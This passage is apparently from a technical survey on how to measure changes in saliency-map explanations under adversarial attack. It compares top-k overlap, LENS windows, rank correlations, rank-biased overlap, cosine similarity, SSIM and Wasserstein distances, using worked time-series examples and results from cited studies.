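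When Kamath and colleagues rewrote the attack to lower LENS precision directly, it became weaker as measured by both LENS and plain overlap. They conclude that an effective attack on the new measures may need fundamentally different ideas. Until someone finds such an attack, a high LENS score under attack shows resistance only to attacks designed for another measure.

### Windows along the time axis

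Carrying LENS over to time series needs one change. A square window on a table would let heart rate match the attribute in the next column, which might be potassium, and reordering the columns would change the score. Since the order of attributes is arbitrary, the window should widen along time only:

N_w(t, d) = {(t′, d) : |t′ − t| ≤ w}

In the worked example with k = 2, the top cells of map A are steps 2 and 4, and a window of one step around them covers steps 1 to 5. The top cells of B, steps 3 and 5, both lie inside this window, so B scores 1. The top cells of C, steps 6 and 8, both lie outside it, so C scores 0. Precision gives the same values. The window therefore separates B from C, which plain top-2 overlap failed to do, but it also raises the chance level from 0.25 to 0.625 because five of the eight cells now count as matches. An unrelated map with two random top cells would score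 1 in 36% of cases, compared with 4% under plain overlap.

Wider windows soon make the measure useless on such a short series (the scores are for recall):

| w | Cells that count as a match | A and B | A and C | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

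The windows cover a smaller share of a longer record. In a table of 48 hours and three attributes with k = 9, windows that extend one hour in each direction along time cover at most 27 of the 144 cells, or 19%. Square windows can cover up to 81 cells, or 56%, because they also extend into the other attributes.

The window's width should depend on the application, and it makes more sense to set it in units of time than in steps, because one step may be a month in a record of clinic visits and two milliseconds in a heart recording. If an experimenter resamples hourly data to ten-minute intervals and keeps w = 1, the tolerance shrinks from an hour to ten minutes. The window can also include Razmi and colleagues' condition on sign, so that a high positive score matches only a positive one nearby. Without this condition, ranking scores by absolute value would not reveal an attack that moved a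 score by one hour and reversed its sign.

A window gives full credit to a peak that moves by w steps but none to a peak that moves one step further. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, use a more gradual measure that needs no top set. They average each map over windows of 3 by 3 pixels, convert the scores to shares of the total, and compute 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the maps. This divergence measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. A version that averages over three time steps gives 0.93 for A and B and 0.67 for A and C. Without averaging, the values are 0.70 and 0.52, so averaging widens the gap between B and C. However, it also raises C's score to 0.67, which a reader could easily mistake for fair agreement even though C's peaks are in the wrong half of the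 series.

In Repetto and colleagues' experiments on skin images, this agreement was 0.75 after an attack on plain gradient maps from a ResNet50, while SSIM, a visual similarity index based on brightness, contrast and structure, fell to 0.29. They conclude that tolerating shifts in position suits data with spatial structure, and that stricter measures may suit tabular data better. A multivariate time series falls between the two, because only its time axis has such structure.

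### Closeness of meaning in text

Exact comparison causes a similar problem for explanations of text classifiers. If an attacker replaces words with synonyms, the explanation may list the synonyms, and the original words are then counted as lost. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) instead gives partial credit for words with similar meanings. One of the measures it modifies is the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. For two lists of equal length with a plain overlap of o, the index equals o/(2 − o), so an overlap of 0.67 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.5.

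In the weighted version, each word a in the original list A has a partner M(a) in the altered list B, either the same word or the one that replaced it. A function Syn gives the pair a value from 0 to 1:

weighted Jaccard = Σ Syn(a, M(a)) / |A ∪ B|

If an attack replaces all three words in a list, and the closeness values between the original words and their replacements are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the ordinary index is 0. The weighted index is 1.8/6 = 0.3, or 1.8/3 = 0.6 if each original word and its replacement count as one word in the denominator. In a patient's description of a rash, replacing "worried" with "alarmed" and "really sick" with "real sickly" gave an ordinary index of 0.40 and a weighted index of 0.64.

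Burger applied the weighting to attacks already scored with the ordinary index. On a set of symptom descriptions, the success rate, averaged over four thresholds for success, fell from 64% to 8%. It fell only to 28% with a thesaurus that treats words as either synonyms or not, so the scale of closeness matters a good deal for this index. Some fall was certain because the weighting, like a wider window, can only raise similarity. Burger considers the results understated, but the attacks were not designed to beat the weighted measure, and attacks that were might succeed more often.

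This method is stricter than LENS in one respect, because it gives each original word one partner, so the same match can't count for several words. A measure for time series could likewise pair the top cells of two maps one to one and give each pair less credit the further apart its cells are in time. It could also give some credit for a move between related attributes, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, but someone would have to decide how much each move should count.

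## Correlation measures, from ranks to values

Top-k overlap leaves out most of the map, and its result depends heavily on k. Correlation measures use every cell, so there is no k to choose. Some compare only the cells' ranks, while others compare the scores themselves.

### Spearman's rho, Kendall's tau and the footrule

To compare two maps by order, rank the n cells of each from 1 for the highest score to n for the lowest. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks cells by absolute score, as many experiments do, which again hides changes of sign. Let Rᵢ and R′ᵢ be the ranks of cell i in the original and altered maps. Spearman's rho is based on the squared differences between them:

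ρ = 1 − 6 Σ (Rᵢ − R′ᵢ)² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's tau looks at pairs of cells instead. A pair is concordant if the same cell ranks higher in both maps, and discordant if the order is reversed. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs,

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Both coefficients are 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and they average 0 for unrelated maps. Spearman's footrule is a distance, so 0 means identical orders. It adds up the absolute differences in rank:

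F = Σ |Rᵢ − R′ᵢ|

Its maximum is n²/2 for even n, and its average for unrelated maps is (n² − 1)/3. For the three example maps, the ranks are:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Map B | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Map C | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The squared differences add up to 40 between A and B and to 156 between A and C, which gives a rho of 0.52 for B and −0.86 for C. Of the 28 pairs of cells, 9 are discordant for B and 24 for C, so tau is 0.36 and −0.71. The footrule is 16 for B and 32 for C, compared with an average of 21 for unrelated maps. C's footrule is the maximum possible even though its order does not fully reverse A's, because every cell in the top half of A's ranking is in the bottom half of C's and vice versa.

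*Uncertainty Gating* recommends tau for detecting local swaps and rho for broader trends. With eight cells, swapping two neighbouring ranks lowers tau by 0.07 but rho by only 0.02. Exchanging the first and last ranks lowers rho by 1.17 and tau by 0.93, because rho squares the rank differences, which gives long moves more weight. Neither coefficient depends on where in the ranking a swap happens, so swapping A's two peaks, with scores of 40 and 30, lowers each coefficient by as much as swapping its two lowest cells, with scores of 3 and 2.

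### No notion of distance in time

B is much closer to A than C is by all three measures, and a reader would judge the same, but this result depends on the shape of map A. Its five highest scores are at steps 1 to 5 and its three lowest are at steps 6 to 8. Shifting the map by one step mostly gives each cell a rank similar to its old one, while shifting it by four steps puts low scores where the high ones were.

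The result reverses for a map that alternates between high and low scores, such as 36, 1, 28, 2, 18, 3, 8, 4. Shifting this map by one step, again with wrapping, puts every high score where a low one was and gives a rho of −0.86. Shifting it by four steps puts high scores where other high scores were and gives a rho of 0.62. Tau is also negative for the one-step shift, at −0.79, and positive for the four-step shift, at 0.43.

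Rank correlation does not account for distance in time, so shuffling the time steps of both maps in the same way would change neither rho nor tau. The smoothing that Kamath and colleagues apply before ranking adds some tolerance for shifts.

Ignoring position helps with multivariate series, because the arbitrary order of the attributes can't affect the result. But ranking all the attributes together can hide a change. In the earlier example where potassium's only high score moves to another hour, rho over the whole table is still 0.90 because heart rate holds the top four ranks before and after. When rho is computed separately for each attribute, it is 1 for heart rate and −0.33 for potassium.

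### Long series and near-zero cells

In a long series, most cells usually have scores close to zero, and their order is largely noise, but rank correlation still counts them. For example, 48 hourly values of three attributes make 144 cells. If nine of those cells matter, 88% of the 10,296 pairs of cells consist of two that do not matter, and only 36 pairs, or 0.3%, consist of two that do.

The next table shows how badly this can mislead. In the first row, an attack leaves the nine important cells unchanged but scrambles the order of the others. In the second, an attack moves the nine important cells to the bottom of the ranking and keeps the others in order. The last column shows a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

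| Change to a map of 144 cells | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Rank-biased overlap (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top nine unchanged, the rest in random order | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| Top nine moved to the bottom, the rest in the same order | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

Rho and tau make the harmless change look like near-total destruction of the map and the destructive change look mild. A low tau after an attack on a long series is therefore weak evidence that the explanation changed in a way a reader would notice, and a high tau is not much better evidence that the explanation survived.

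### Weighting the top of the ranking

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) comes from research on search engines, where users mostly look at the first few results. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, give its formula, which is equivalent to

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × A_d, summed over d = 1, 2, 3, …

where A_d is the overlap of the two top-d sets. RBO is thus a weighted average of top-k overlaps over every k. The parameter p, called persistence, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.9, the weights average out at a depth of ten cells.

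RBO replaces the choice of k with a choice of p, which matters about as much. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) sets p to 1 − 1/n and adds a final term, pⁿ, to account for everything below the last rank. For eight cells, this gives p = 0.875, and B scores 0.68 against A while C scores 0.51. Unrelated maps score 0.66 on average, and 0.51 is the lowest possible score for two maps of eight cells, so these scores do not indicate moderate similarity. With p = 0.5, B scores 0.18 and C scores 0.04, and unrelated maps average 0.25. B is therefore slightly more similar to A than the average unrelated map when p is 0.875, but less similar when p is 0.5.

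Hwang and colleagues deal with this by comparing each measurement with a reference range. They use a statistical model to scramble rankings to various degrees, then compute the average distance between them. They study the randomness of SHAP, an explainer that credits each feature with its average effect on the prediction over many combinations of features, rather than attacks. Running SHAP twice on the same model and the same loan applicant can produce two lists with no feature in common among the top three. The same approach would suit attacks, because it shows whether a distance such as 0.3 is large.

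Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, rejected RBO for their study of attacks on text classifiers, partly because the experimenter has to choose its parameter p. They also argue that p describes how patient a user is, and that a test of whether an explanation reflects the model should not depend on users. That objection is weaker when the goal is to measure what a doctor or engineer would notice.

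Another remedy is to compute Kendall's tau over only the top-ranked features. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) computes one tau over all features and another over the top k. On synthetic vehicle data, the top eight features stayed the same across resampled and perturbed runs, with a tau of 0.98 for k = 8. This works well when both lists have the same top cells, but if an attack replaces some of them, the experimenter needs a rule for cells that appear in only one list.

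Weighted versions of tau cover the whole ranking but count errors near the top more heavily. Corsi and Urbano mention several, including τ_ap, by Yilmaz and colleagues. For each cell below first place in one map, τ_ap computes the share of higher-ranked cells that also rank above that cell in the other map. It then averages these shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Its weights fall too slowly for a map in which only nine cells matter. In the example with 144 cells, τ_ap raises the score for the harmless change only from 0.12 to 0.23, while the destructive change still scores 0.88 if the original map is the reference and 0.64 if the altered map is.

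### Ties and unequal lists

Sparse maps have many cells with a score of exactly zero, and some explainers produce ties by design. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) explains a time-series classifier by finding a few segments that influence its output. Each time step gets the score of the most influential segment that covers it, or zero if none does. The map therefore consists of flat blocks of tied scores, so most of its ranks are arbitrary.

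Breaking ties by position inflates rank correlation just as it inflates top-k overlap. For two 144-cell maps that each have nine non-zero scores but share no non-zero cells, tau is about 0.76. Corsi and Urbano found the same kind of inflation in search engine rankings, where software broke ties by document number.

Statisticians have two standard corrections for ties. Tau-a is the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties, and for the two sparse maps it is −0.01. Tau-b divides by the geometric mean of the number of untied pairs in each map, and gives −0.06. Tau-b is the safer choice for sparse maps, because a map with nine different non-zero scores has a tau-b of 1 with itself but a tau-a of only 0.12. Papers do not always make clear which they used. *Uncertainty Gating* prints a formula that divides by all pairs, as tau-a does, but uses the software library SciPy, whose default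 is tau-b.

RBO has the same problem, and Corsi and Urbano work out three versions that handle ties. One assumes that tied items share a rank, another averages over all possible orders of the tied items, and the last corrects for the information lost to ties. For the two sparse maps above, with p = 0.9, the version with shared ranks gives 0.39, because once the depth reaches ten, both top sets include every zero in the table and their overlap jumps to 1. Averaging over all orders gives 0.04, which is much more sensible for maps that highlight entirely different cells.

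Attacks on text can also change the number of items, because a replacement word may break into more pieces than the original. Ordinary correlations can't compare lists of different lengths, so Manna and Sett use an extension of Kendall's tau that allows both ties and missing items. Most attacks on time series change the values in the table but not its shape. Items would be missing, though, if an attacker added or deleted a hospital visit, or if an experimenter kept only the top cells of each map.

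### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Measures on values take the size of the scores into account. Cosine similarity treats each map as a vector and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(Φ, Φ′) = Σ ΦᵢΦ′ᵢ / (‖Φ‖ × ‖Φ′‖)

where ‖Φ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Multiplying every score in a map by the same positive number does not change the result. Large scores dominate, because the formula multiplies scores together. In map A, the two peaks account for 93% of the sum of squares, so cosine similarity behaves like top-k overlap without a sharp cut-off, and noise among the near-zero cells hardly affects it.

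Cosine similarity is also sensitive to changes of sign. It falls to 0.20 in the earlier case where an attack turned the scores 6, −5, 1 and 0.5 into 6, 5, 1 and 0.5.

The cosine similarity is 0.41 between A and B and 0.21 between A and C, so B is closer to A by this measure. However, when scores are never negative, even unrelated maps have a positive cosine similarity, and random reorderings of A average 0.47. B, which is A moved by one step, is therefore slightly less similar to A than a random reordering is on average.

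Pearson correlation subtracts each map's mean score before computing the cosine, which removes this built-in similarity. It is −0.11 for B and −0.48 for C. The following table compares the measures on the worked example:

| Measure | A and B | A and C | Average for random reorderings of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.52 | −0.86 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.36 | −0.71 | 0 |
| RBO, p = 0.875 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
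| Cosine similarity | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Pearson correlation | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 397 | 530 | 359 |

B scores well above a random map on rho and tau, but slightly below a random map on the three measures that use values. Rho and tau are higher because they use ranks, which count the cells around the peaks, and the shift preserves the order of those cells fairly well. The other three measures depend almost entirely on the peaks, which no longer coincide.

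Pearson correlation becomes unstable when a map is nearly flat. Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, show that two tiny changes to such a map can produce very different correlations. For example, if the scores 13, 12, 13, 12, 13, 12, 13, 12 become 12, 13, 12, 13, 12, 13, 12, 13, each score moves by only one point and the cosine similarity is 0.997, but the Pearson correlation is −1.

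The list of top features can change even when cosine similarity is high. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) measured how small perturbations change the explanations of models that detect intrusions in network traffic. For the XGBoost model, the cosine similarity was 0.997, but the median Jaccard index of the top five features was 0.667, meaning that one of the five had been replaced. If the fifth and sixth features have similar, small scores, swapping them barely changes the cosine similarity, but the swap can matter to someone who uses all five top features.

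### Mean squared error and structural similarity

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the scores, (1/n) Σ (Φᵢ − Φ′ᵢ)². Unlike the correlations, it depends on the overall size of the scores. If an attack doubled every score in map A, the pattern would be unchanged and the cosine and Pearson correlation would both be 1, but the error would be 336, not far below the 397 for B. Normalising the maps first would remove this effect.

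Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, compared saliency maps for small colour photographs using mean squared error, Pearson correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM). They wanted to make the maps more stable, and one of their methods keeps the network's weights small. This could shrink the gradients, which would lower the squared error even if the maps were no more alike in pattern, so the other two measures are better evidence that the method works. Pearson correlation between the maps before and after a perturbation rose with their methods. They describe the altered images as adversarially perturbed, but these tests added random noise, so the results are little evidence of stability against a determined attacker.

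SSIM was designed to compare pictures. It slides a small window over both maps, computes a score in each position, and averages the scores. With means μ and μ′, variances v and v′, and covariance s inside the window, the score is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2s + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(v + v′ + c₂))

where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. One might expect the windows to make SSIM tolerant of shifts, but it still compares the same positions in both maps. With windows of three time steps and no constants, SSIM is −0.25 for A and B and −0.12 for A and C, so it rates C as the closer match. Where A has a peak, B often has a dip, which gives a strongly negative covariance. C is nearly flat in the places where A has its peaks, which gives a covariance close to zero. If one window covers the whole series, SSIM equals the Pearson correlation in this example and puts B ahead again.

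For a table with several attributes, SSIM and LENS should both use windows along the time axis only. Even then, the worked example gives little reason to trust SSIM.

### The link between tau and cosine similarity

Kendall's tau has been a standard measure in research on attacks against image explanations, but it is a poor training target. Networks learn by following gradients, and tau changes only when two scores swap places. Between swaps its gradient is zero, which gives training no direction. Cosine similarity, by contrast, changes smoothly with every score.

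Earlier defences used the sum of absolute differences between maps as a substitute for tau. Wang and Kong show three altered maps that are equally far from the original by that distance but have very different values of tau. They propose cosine similarity instead and support the choice with a theorem. Let Y be the original map, with random positive scores, and let X and X′ be two altered maps without negative scores. Suppose a series of steps leads from X to X′, where each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one, and no step raises the cosine similarity with Y. Then the expected tau with Y is at least as high for X as for X′.

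The main idea of the proof is that swapping the scores of two cells in one map lowers the cosine similarity exactly when the two cells were in the same order in both maps. The swap reverses their order in that map, so a concordant pair becomes discordant and tau tends to fall as well.

The theorem holds only on average, and it assumes that a suitable series of steps exists. In simulations with up to ten cells, Wang and Kong found one in at least 80% of cases. For individual maps, the two measures can give very different results. Suppose an attack keeps A's two peaks but reverses the order of the other six cells, giving 4, 40, 2, 30, 3, 5, 7, 9. The cosine similarity with A is 0.98, but tau is −0.07. Most readers would find the cosine more appropriate here, since the peaks are still at the same two time steps. For map B, the cosine similarity is only 0.41, but tau is 0.36.

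In training, Wang and Kong add a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × (1 − cos(IG(x), IG(x̃)))

where IG is the integrated gradients map, x̃ is an attacked version of the input x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on three sets of small images with an attack that lowers top-k overlap. The table shows Kendall's tau after the attack for networks trained with TRADES, an existing defence against changes of prediction, alone and with a penalty based on either Pearson correlation or cosine similarity.

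| Training | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| TRADES with Pearson penalty | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| TRADES with cosine penalty | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The cosine penalty helped greatly on two data sets and made almost no difference on the third, the digits. Wang and Kong state that it improved every defence they combined it with, but on the digits, standard adversarial training had a tau of 0.18 without the penalty and 0.16 with it. Pearson correlation did nearly as well as cosine similarity on the digits and clearly worse on the photographs, so the evidence for preferring cosine similarity comes mostly from the two data sets where the penalty helped.

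Cosine similarity also allows guarantees. In *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), the same two researchers average the saliency map over many random inputs within a distance r of the real one. A small attack moves the centre of this region slightly, so most of the region stays the same. For any attack up to a given size, the cosine similarity between the averaged maps h before and after is at least

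‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²u²)

where M is an upper limit on the size of the maps, and u is the volume that belongs to only one of the two regions, divided by the volume of one region. A larger r makes u smaller and the guarantee stronger. But if r is very large, every input gets nearly the same averaged map, which then explains nothing about a particular input.

In their tests on attacked images, averaging raised tau from 0.17 to 0.38 for an ordinary network with integrated gradients, while top-k overlap rose only from 0.47 to 0.53. For a network trained to have stable maps, averaging lowered tau from 0.51 to 0.45. The guarantee does not cover tau or top-k overlap, and the intrusion detection results show that the top features can change even when cosine similarity is above 0.99.

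### Rank correlation on time series

Balestra and colleagues made the most extensive use of rank correlation on time series, but their study involved no attacker. They tested whether saliency maps stay the same when the data shift in time or when attributes swap positions. They used five data sets with one attribute each, two on electricity demand and the others on wine, heart recordings and sensor readings. They placed each series in a larger table with four attributes and filled the remaining cells with random noise. The real data filled 15% of the table, near its beginning, middle or end.

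They trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a TCN (which slides filters along the series) and a Transformer (which relies on attention) on these tables. They explained the networks' outputs with integrated gradients, feature permutation (which shuffles values and records how the output changes) and feature ablation (which replaces values with a fixed one). For each series, they compared how each explainer ranked the real data at the three positions. They matched each reading with the same reading at the other positions, so an explainer that followed the data perfectly would get a tau of 1 despite the shift.

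Average values of tau for two of the explainers were:

| Data | Permutation: LSTM | TCN | Transformer | Integrated gradients: LSTM | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power Demand (PD) | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Wine | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Italy Power Demand | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Two Lead ECG | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
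| Mote Strain | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The LSTM appears far more consistent than the other two networks, but Balestra and colleagues warn against reading this as a strength. The LSTM's maps concentrate importance in the last time steps, regardless of where the real data are. If a score depends mainly on how recent a time step is, the scores on the real data will keep the same order wherever the data are placed.

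A second measure, recall@k, supports this reading. It is the share of the real data's cells that appear among the k highest-scored cells in the whole table. For the LSTM on Power Demand with feature permutation, the maps were almost perfectly consistent (tau was 0.94) but missed almost all of the real data's cells, with a recall of 0.04 when the data was in the first position and 0 in the other two. Random maps would have a recall of about 0.15 if k equals the number of real cells. The recall values may be unreliable, because those for the middle and end positions are identical in every row, which looks like a copying error.

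With feature ablation on the same data, the Transformer showed the opposite pattern, with recall between 0.83 and 0.93 but a tau of −0.05. Its maps highlighted most of the real data but ranked the cells within it in no stable order. Balestra and colleagues treat all the real cells as equally important when they compute recall, so by that standard there is no correct order among those cells, and a low tau there is hardly a failure.

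In a further experiment, they swapped the attribute containing the real data with a noise attribute. With feature permutation on Power Demand, tau was 0.97 for the LSTM, 0.68 for the TCN and 0.04 for the Transformer. They trained separate networks on the swapped and unswapped data, so a low tau may reflect differences between the networks as well as a fault in the explainer. Some of their charts show absolute correlations, which would make a reversed order look like agreement, but this matters little here because the few negative averages for tau go no lower than −0.11.

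Work from 2026 on time series also measures stability without an attacker. *EXCODER* (2026) trains each classifier five times from different random starts and compares the saliency maps by cosine similarity. Zhang and colleagues tested CoLaX with noise, rescaling and time shifts. After time shifts, Spearman's rho was 0.96, but the Jaccard index of the top cells was 0.72. Large blocks of tied zeros may partly explain the high rho. Wang and colleagues do attack time-series explainers, but they report agreement with a reference mask instead of a correlation.

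## Optimal-transport distances along the time axis

Optimal transport accounts for how far scores have moved along the time axis, whereas rank correlation and cosine similarity only compare each cell of one map with the same cell of the other. It treats the scores as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one map's piles into the other's. This minimum is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance.

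### Mass, plans and costs

The mass at a time step is its share of the map's total score, so each map has a total mass of 1. The ground distance dᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from step i to step j, which for a time series is usually |i − j|. A transport plan is a table P in which Pᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from step i to step j. Its entries can't be negative, its rows must add up to the original map, and its columns must add up to the altered map. The cost of a plan is

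cost(P) = Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ

and the 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the cost of the cheapest plan. With |i − j| as the ground distance, the unit is time steps. A distance of 2 means that the mass has to move two steps on average.

One valid plan from A to B copies the shift that produced B. It moves 98% of the mass one step later and the remaining 2% from step 8 back to step 1, for an average distance of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 7 = 1.12 time steps. An optimal plan leaves 2% of the mass at step 1, so no mass has to move back and the average distance falls to 0.84 time steps.

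### The running-total formula

In general, finding the cheapest plan means solving an optimisation problem, but along a single axis there is a shortcut. Let Fᵢ be the running total of the original map up to step i, and F′ᵢ that of the altered map. If the original map has 45% of its mass in the first two steps and the altered map has 7%, then any plan must carry at least 38% across the gap between steps 2 and 3. The same is true of every gap, so no plan can cost less than the sum of these differences. A plan that moves the mass without changing its order carries exactly this minimum across each gap, so

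W₁ = Σᵢ |Fᵢ − F′ᵢ|

The documentation of SciPy's *wasserstein_distance* gives the same formula as an integral. For the three example maps, the running totals in percent are:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | 45 | 54 | 84 | 91 | 95 | 98 | 100 | |
| Map B | 2 | 7 | 47 | 56 | 86 | 93 | 97 | 100 | |
| Map C | 7 | 11 | 14 | 16 | 21 | 61 | 70 | 100 | |
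| Difference, A and B | 3 | 38 | 7 | 28 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 84 |
| Difference, A and C | 2 | 34 | 40 | 68 | 70 | 34 | 28 | 0 | 276 |

The optimal-transport distance is 0.84 time steps between A and B and 2.76 between A and C. Top-2 overlap is 0 for both pairs. Random reorderings of A are 1.45 steps from A on average, so B is clearly closer to A than an unrelated map with the same scores, and C is much further away. B did slightly worse than a random reordering on cosine similarity, Pearson correlation and mean squared error.

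The Wasserstein distance also depends less on the shape of the map than rank correlation does. For the alternating map 36, 1, 28, 2, 18, 3, 8, 4, Spearman's rho was much higher after a four-step shift than after a one-step shift, whereas the Wasserstein distance is larger for the four-step shift (1.40) than for the one-step shift (0.80).

W₁ is never smaller than the distance between the two maps' centres of mass. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this distance came closest to the change they perceived. The centres of A, B and C are at 3.28, 4.12 and 6.00, so the centre moves 0.84 steps from A to B and 2.72 from A to C. The two measures differ when mass moves in both directions. If a single peak at step 4 splits into equal halves at steps 2 and 6, the centre stays at step 4 but W₁ is 2.

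When the time steps are unevenly spaced, as hospital visits are, each difference should be multiplied by the length of its gap:

W₁ = Σᵢ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × |Fᵢ − F′ᵢ|

If visits take place in months 0, 1 and 12, moving all the saliency mass from the second visit to the third gives a transport distance of 11 when time is measured in months, instead of 1 when it is measured in visits.

### Evidence that scores move

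A distance based on movement is most useful if saliency scores move when the input changes. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, found such movement in a weather model, using random noise rather than an attack. They explained a neural network's forecasts of rain around Paris by its gradients with respect to high-altitude wind over France, and compared the gradient maps before and after adding noise to the wind. At low noise levels the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 km on average, or about four to six grid cells. When the network's forecasts were fed back in to predict five hours ahead, the centre moved by about 115 km.

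They trace part of the movement to max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that passes on only the highest value in each small window. The gradient calculation assigns all the credit to the position that held this value, so if noise makes a neighbour slightly higher, the credit moves there. Convolutional networks for time series often use max pooling too, so their saliency maps could shift in the same way.

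Essafouri and colleagues also inspected the optimal transport plan and found that mass mostly moved to adjacent places. This is weaker evidence, because the plan is chosen to keep moves short, whatever caused the change. If noise raised some cells and lowered others independently, the plan would still show movement between neighbours.

The 2-Wasserstein distance (W₂) is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that saliency mass must move to turn one map into the other. Squaring gives long moves more weight than they have in the 1-Wasserstein distance (W₁), which averages the unsquared distances. If all the mass moves one hour, both distances are 1. If a tenth of it moves ten hours and the rest stays in place, W₁ is still 1 but W₂ is about 3.2.

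### One distance per attribute

Razmi and colleagues introduced a Wasserstein distance as their third measure for health records, next to the two modified top-k overlaps. They compute one distance for each attribute over time and add them up:

distance = Σ_d W₁(Φ′_d, Φ_d)

where Φ_d and Φ′_d are the original and altered scores of attribute d. They keep the attributes apart, so the order of the columns can't affect the sum.

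In the earlier example, potassium's scores changed from 9, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 9 and heart rate's stayed the same. Top-4 overlap missed this change, but transport distance detects it. When potassium's scores are converted to shares of their total, two thirds of the mass moves three hours, so potassium's distance is 2 hours. Heart rate's distance is 0, so the sum is 2 hours.

For attacks that steer the map towards a chosen target, Razmi and colleagues divide the distance from the altered map to the target by the distance from the altered map to the original. A ratio below 1 means the altered map is closer to the target than to the original. If an attacker started from A, aimed for C and produced B, the ratio would be 2.06/0.84, or about 2.5. Time units cancel, so ratios from hourly and monthly records are comparable. But the ratio does not show how much the map changed, and it is undefined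 if the map did not change.

### Positions or values

The formula with W₁ leaves open what the mass is and where it sits. In the worked example, the positions are the time steps and the masses are the scores. It is also possible to treat the scores themselves as positions, each with the same mass. The distance then compares two bags of values, and their order in time no longer matters. For two maps of T steps, it comes down to sorting the scores of each and averaging the differences:

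W₁ = (1/T) Σᵢ |Φ₍ᵢ₎ − Φ′₍ᵢ₎|

where Φ₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest score. Maps A, B and C contain the same eight scores, so all the distances between them are 0.

| Comparison | Time steps as positions | Scores as positions |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.84 steps | 0 |
| A and C | 2.76 steps | 0 |
| A and a flat map (12.5% everywhere) | 1.37 steps | 11.25 points |
| A and A with all scores doubled | 0 after normalising | 12.5 points |

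The second version is easy to use by mistake. SciPy's function takes positions first and masses as optional weights, and without weights it gives every value the same mass. Passing in only two saliency maps therefore gives the distance between two unordered collections of values. One of SciPy's examples shows the correct call for a time series. It uses positions 0 and 1, with weights of 3 and 1 in one distribution and 2 and 2 in the other. The result is 0.25 because a quarter of the mass moves one step. Passing in 3, 1 and 2, 2 as values would give 1. The one-dimensional function in Debian's *solver_1d.py*, a file from the Python Optimal Transport library, also takes values first and leaves the weights unset by default.

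Razmi and colleagues' paper leaves unclear which version they used. They describe the distance as the cost of moving mass and recommend it for changes in time series, which suggests that the time steps are the positions. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (Wang, Xiong and Lou, 2023) uses the distance to limit changes to the input and also sums over time steps. Xiong and Lou co-wrote both papers. However, RETAIN's scores can be negative, and their total can change under attack. Using time steps as positions requires a rule for both cases, which Razmi and colleagues do not give, while comparing bags of values requires no such rule. The lead author's dissertation, *Defensive Machine Learning Techniques for Countering Adversarial Attacks* (Razmi Marani, 2023), repeats the formula in almost the same words.

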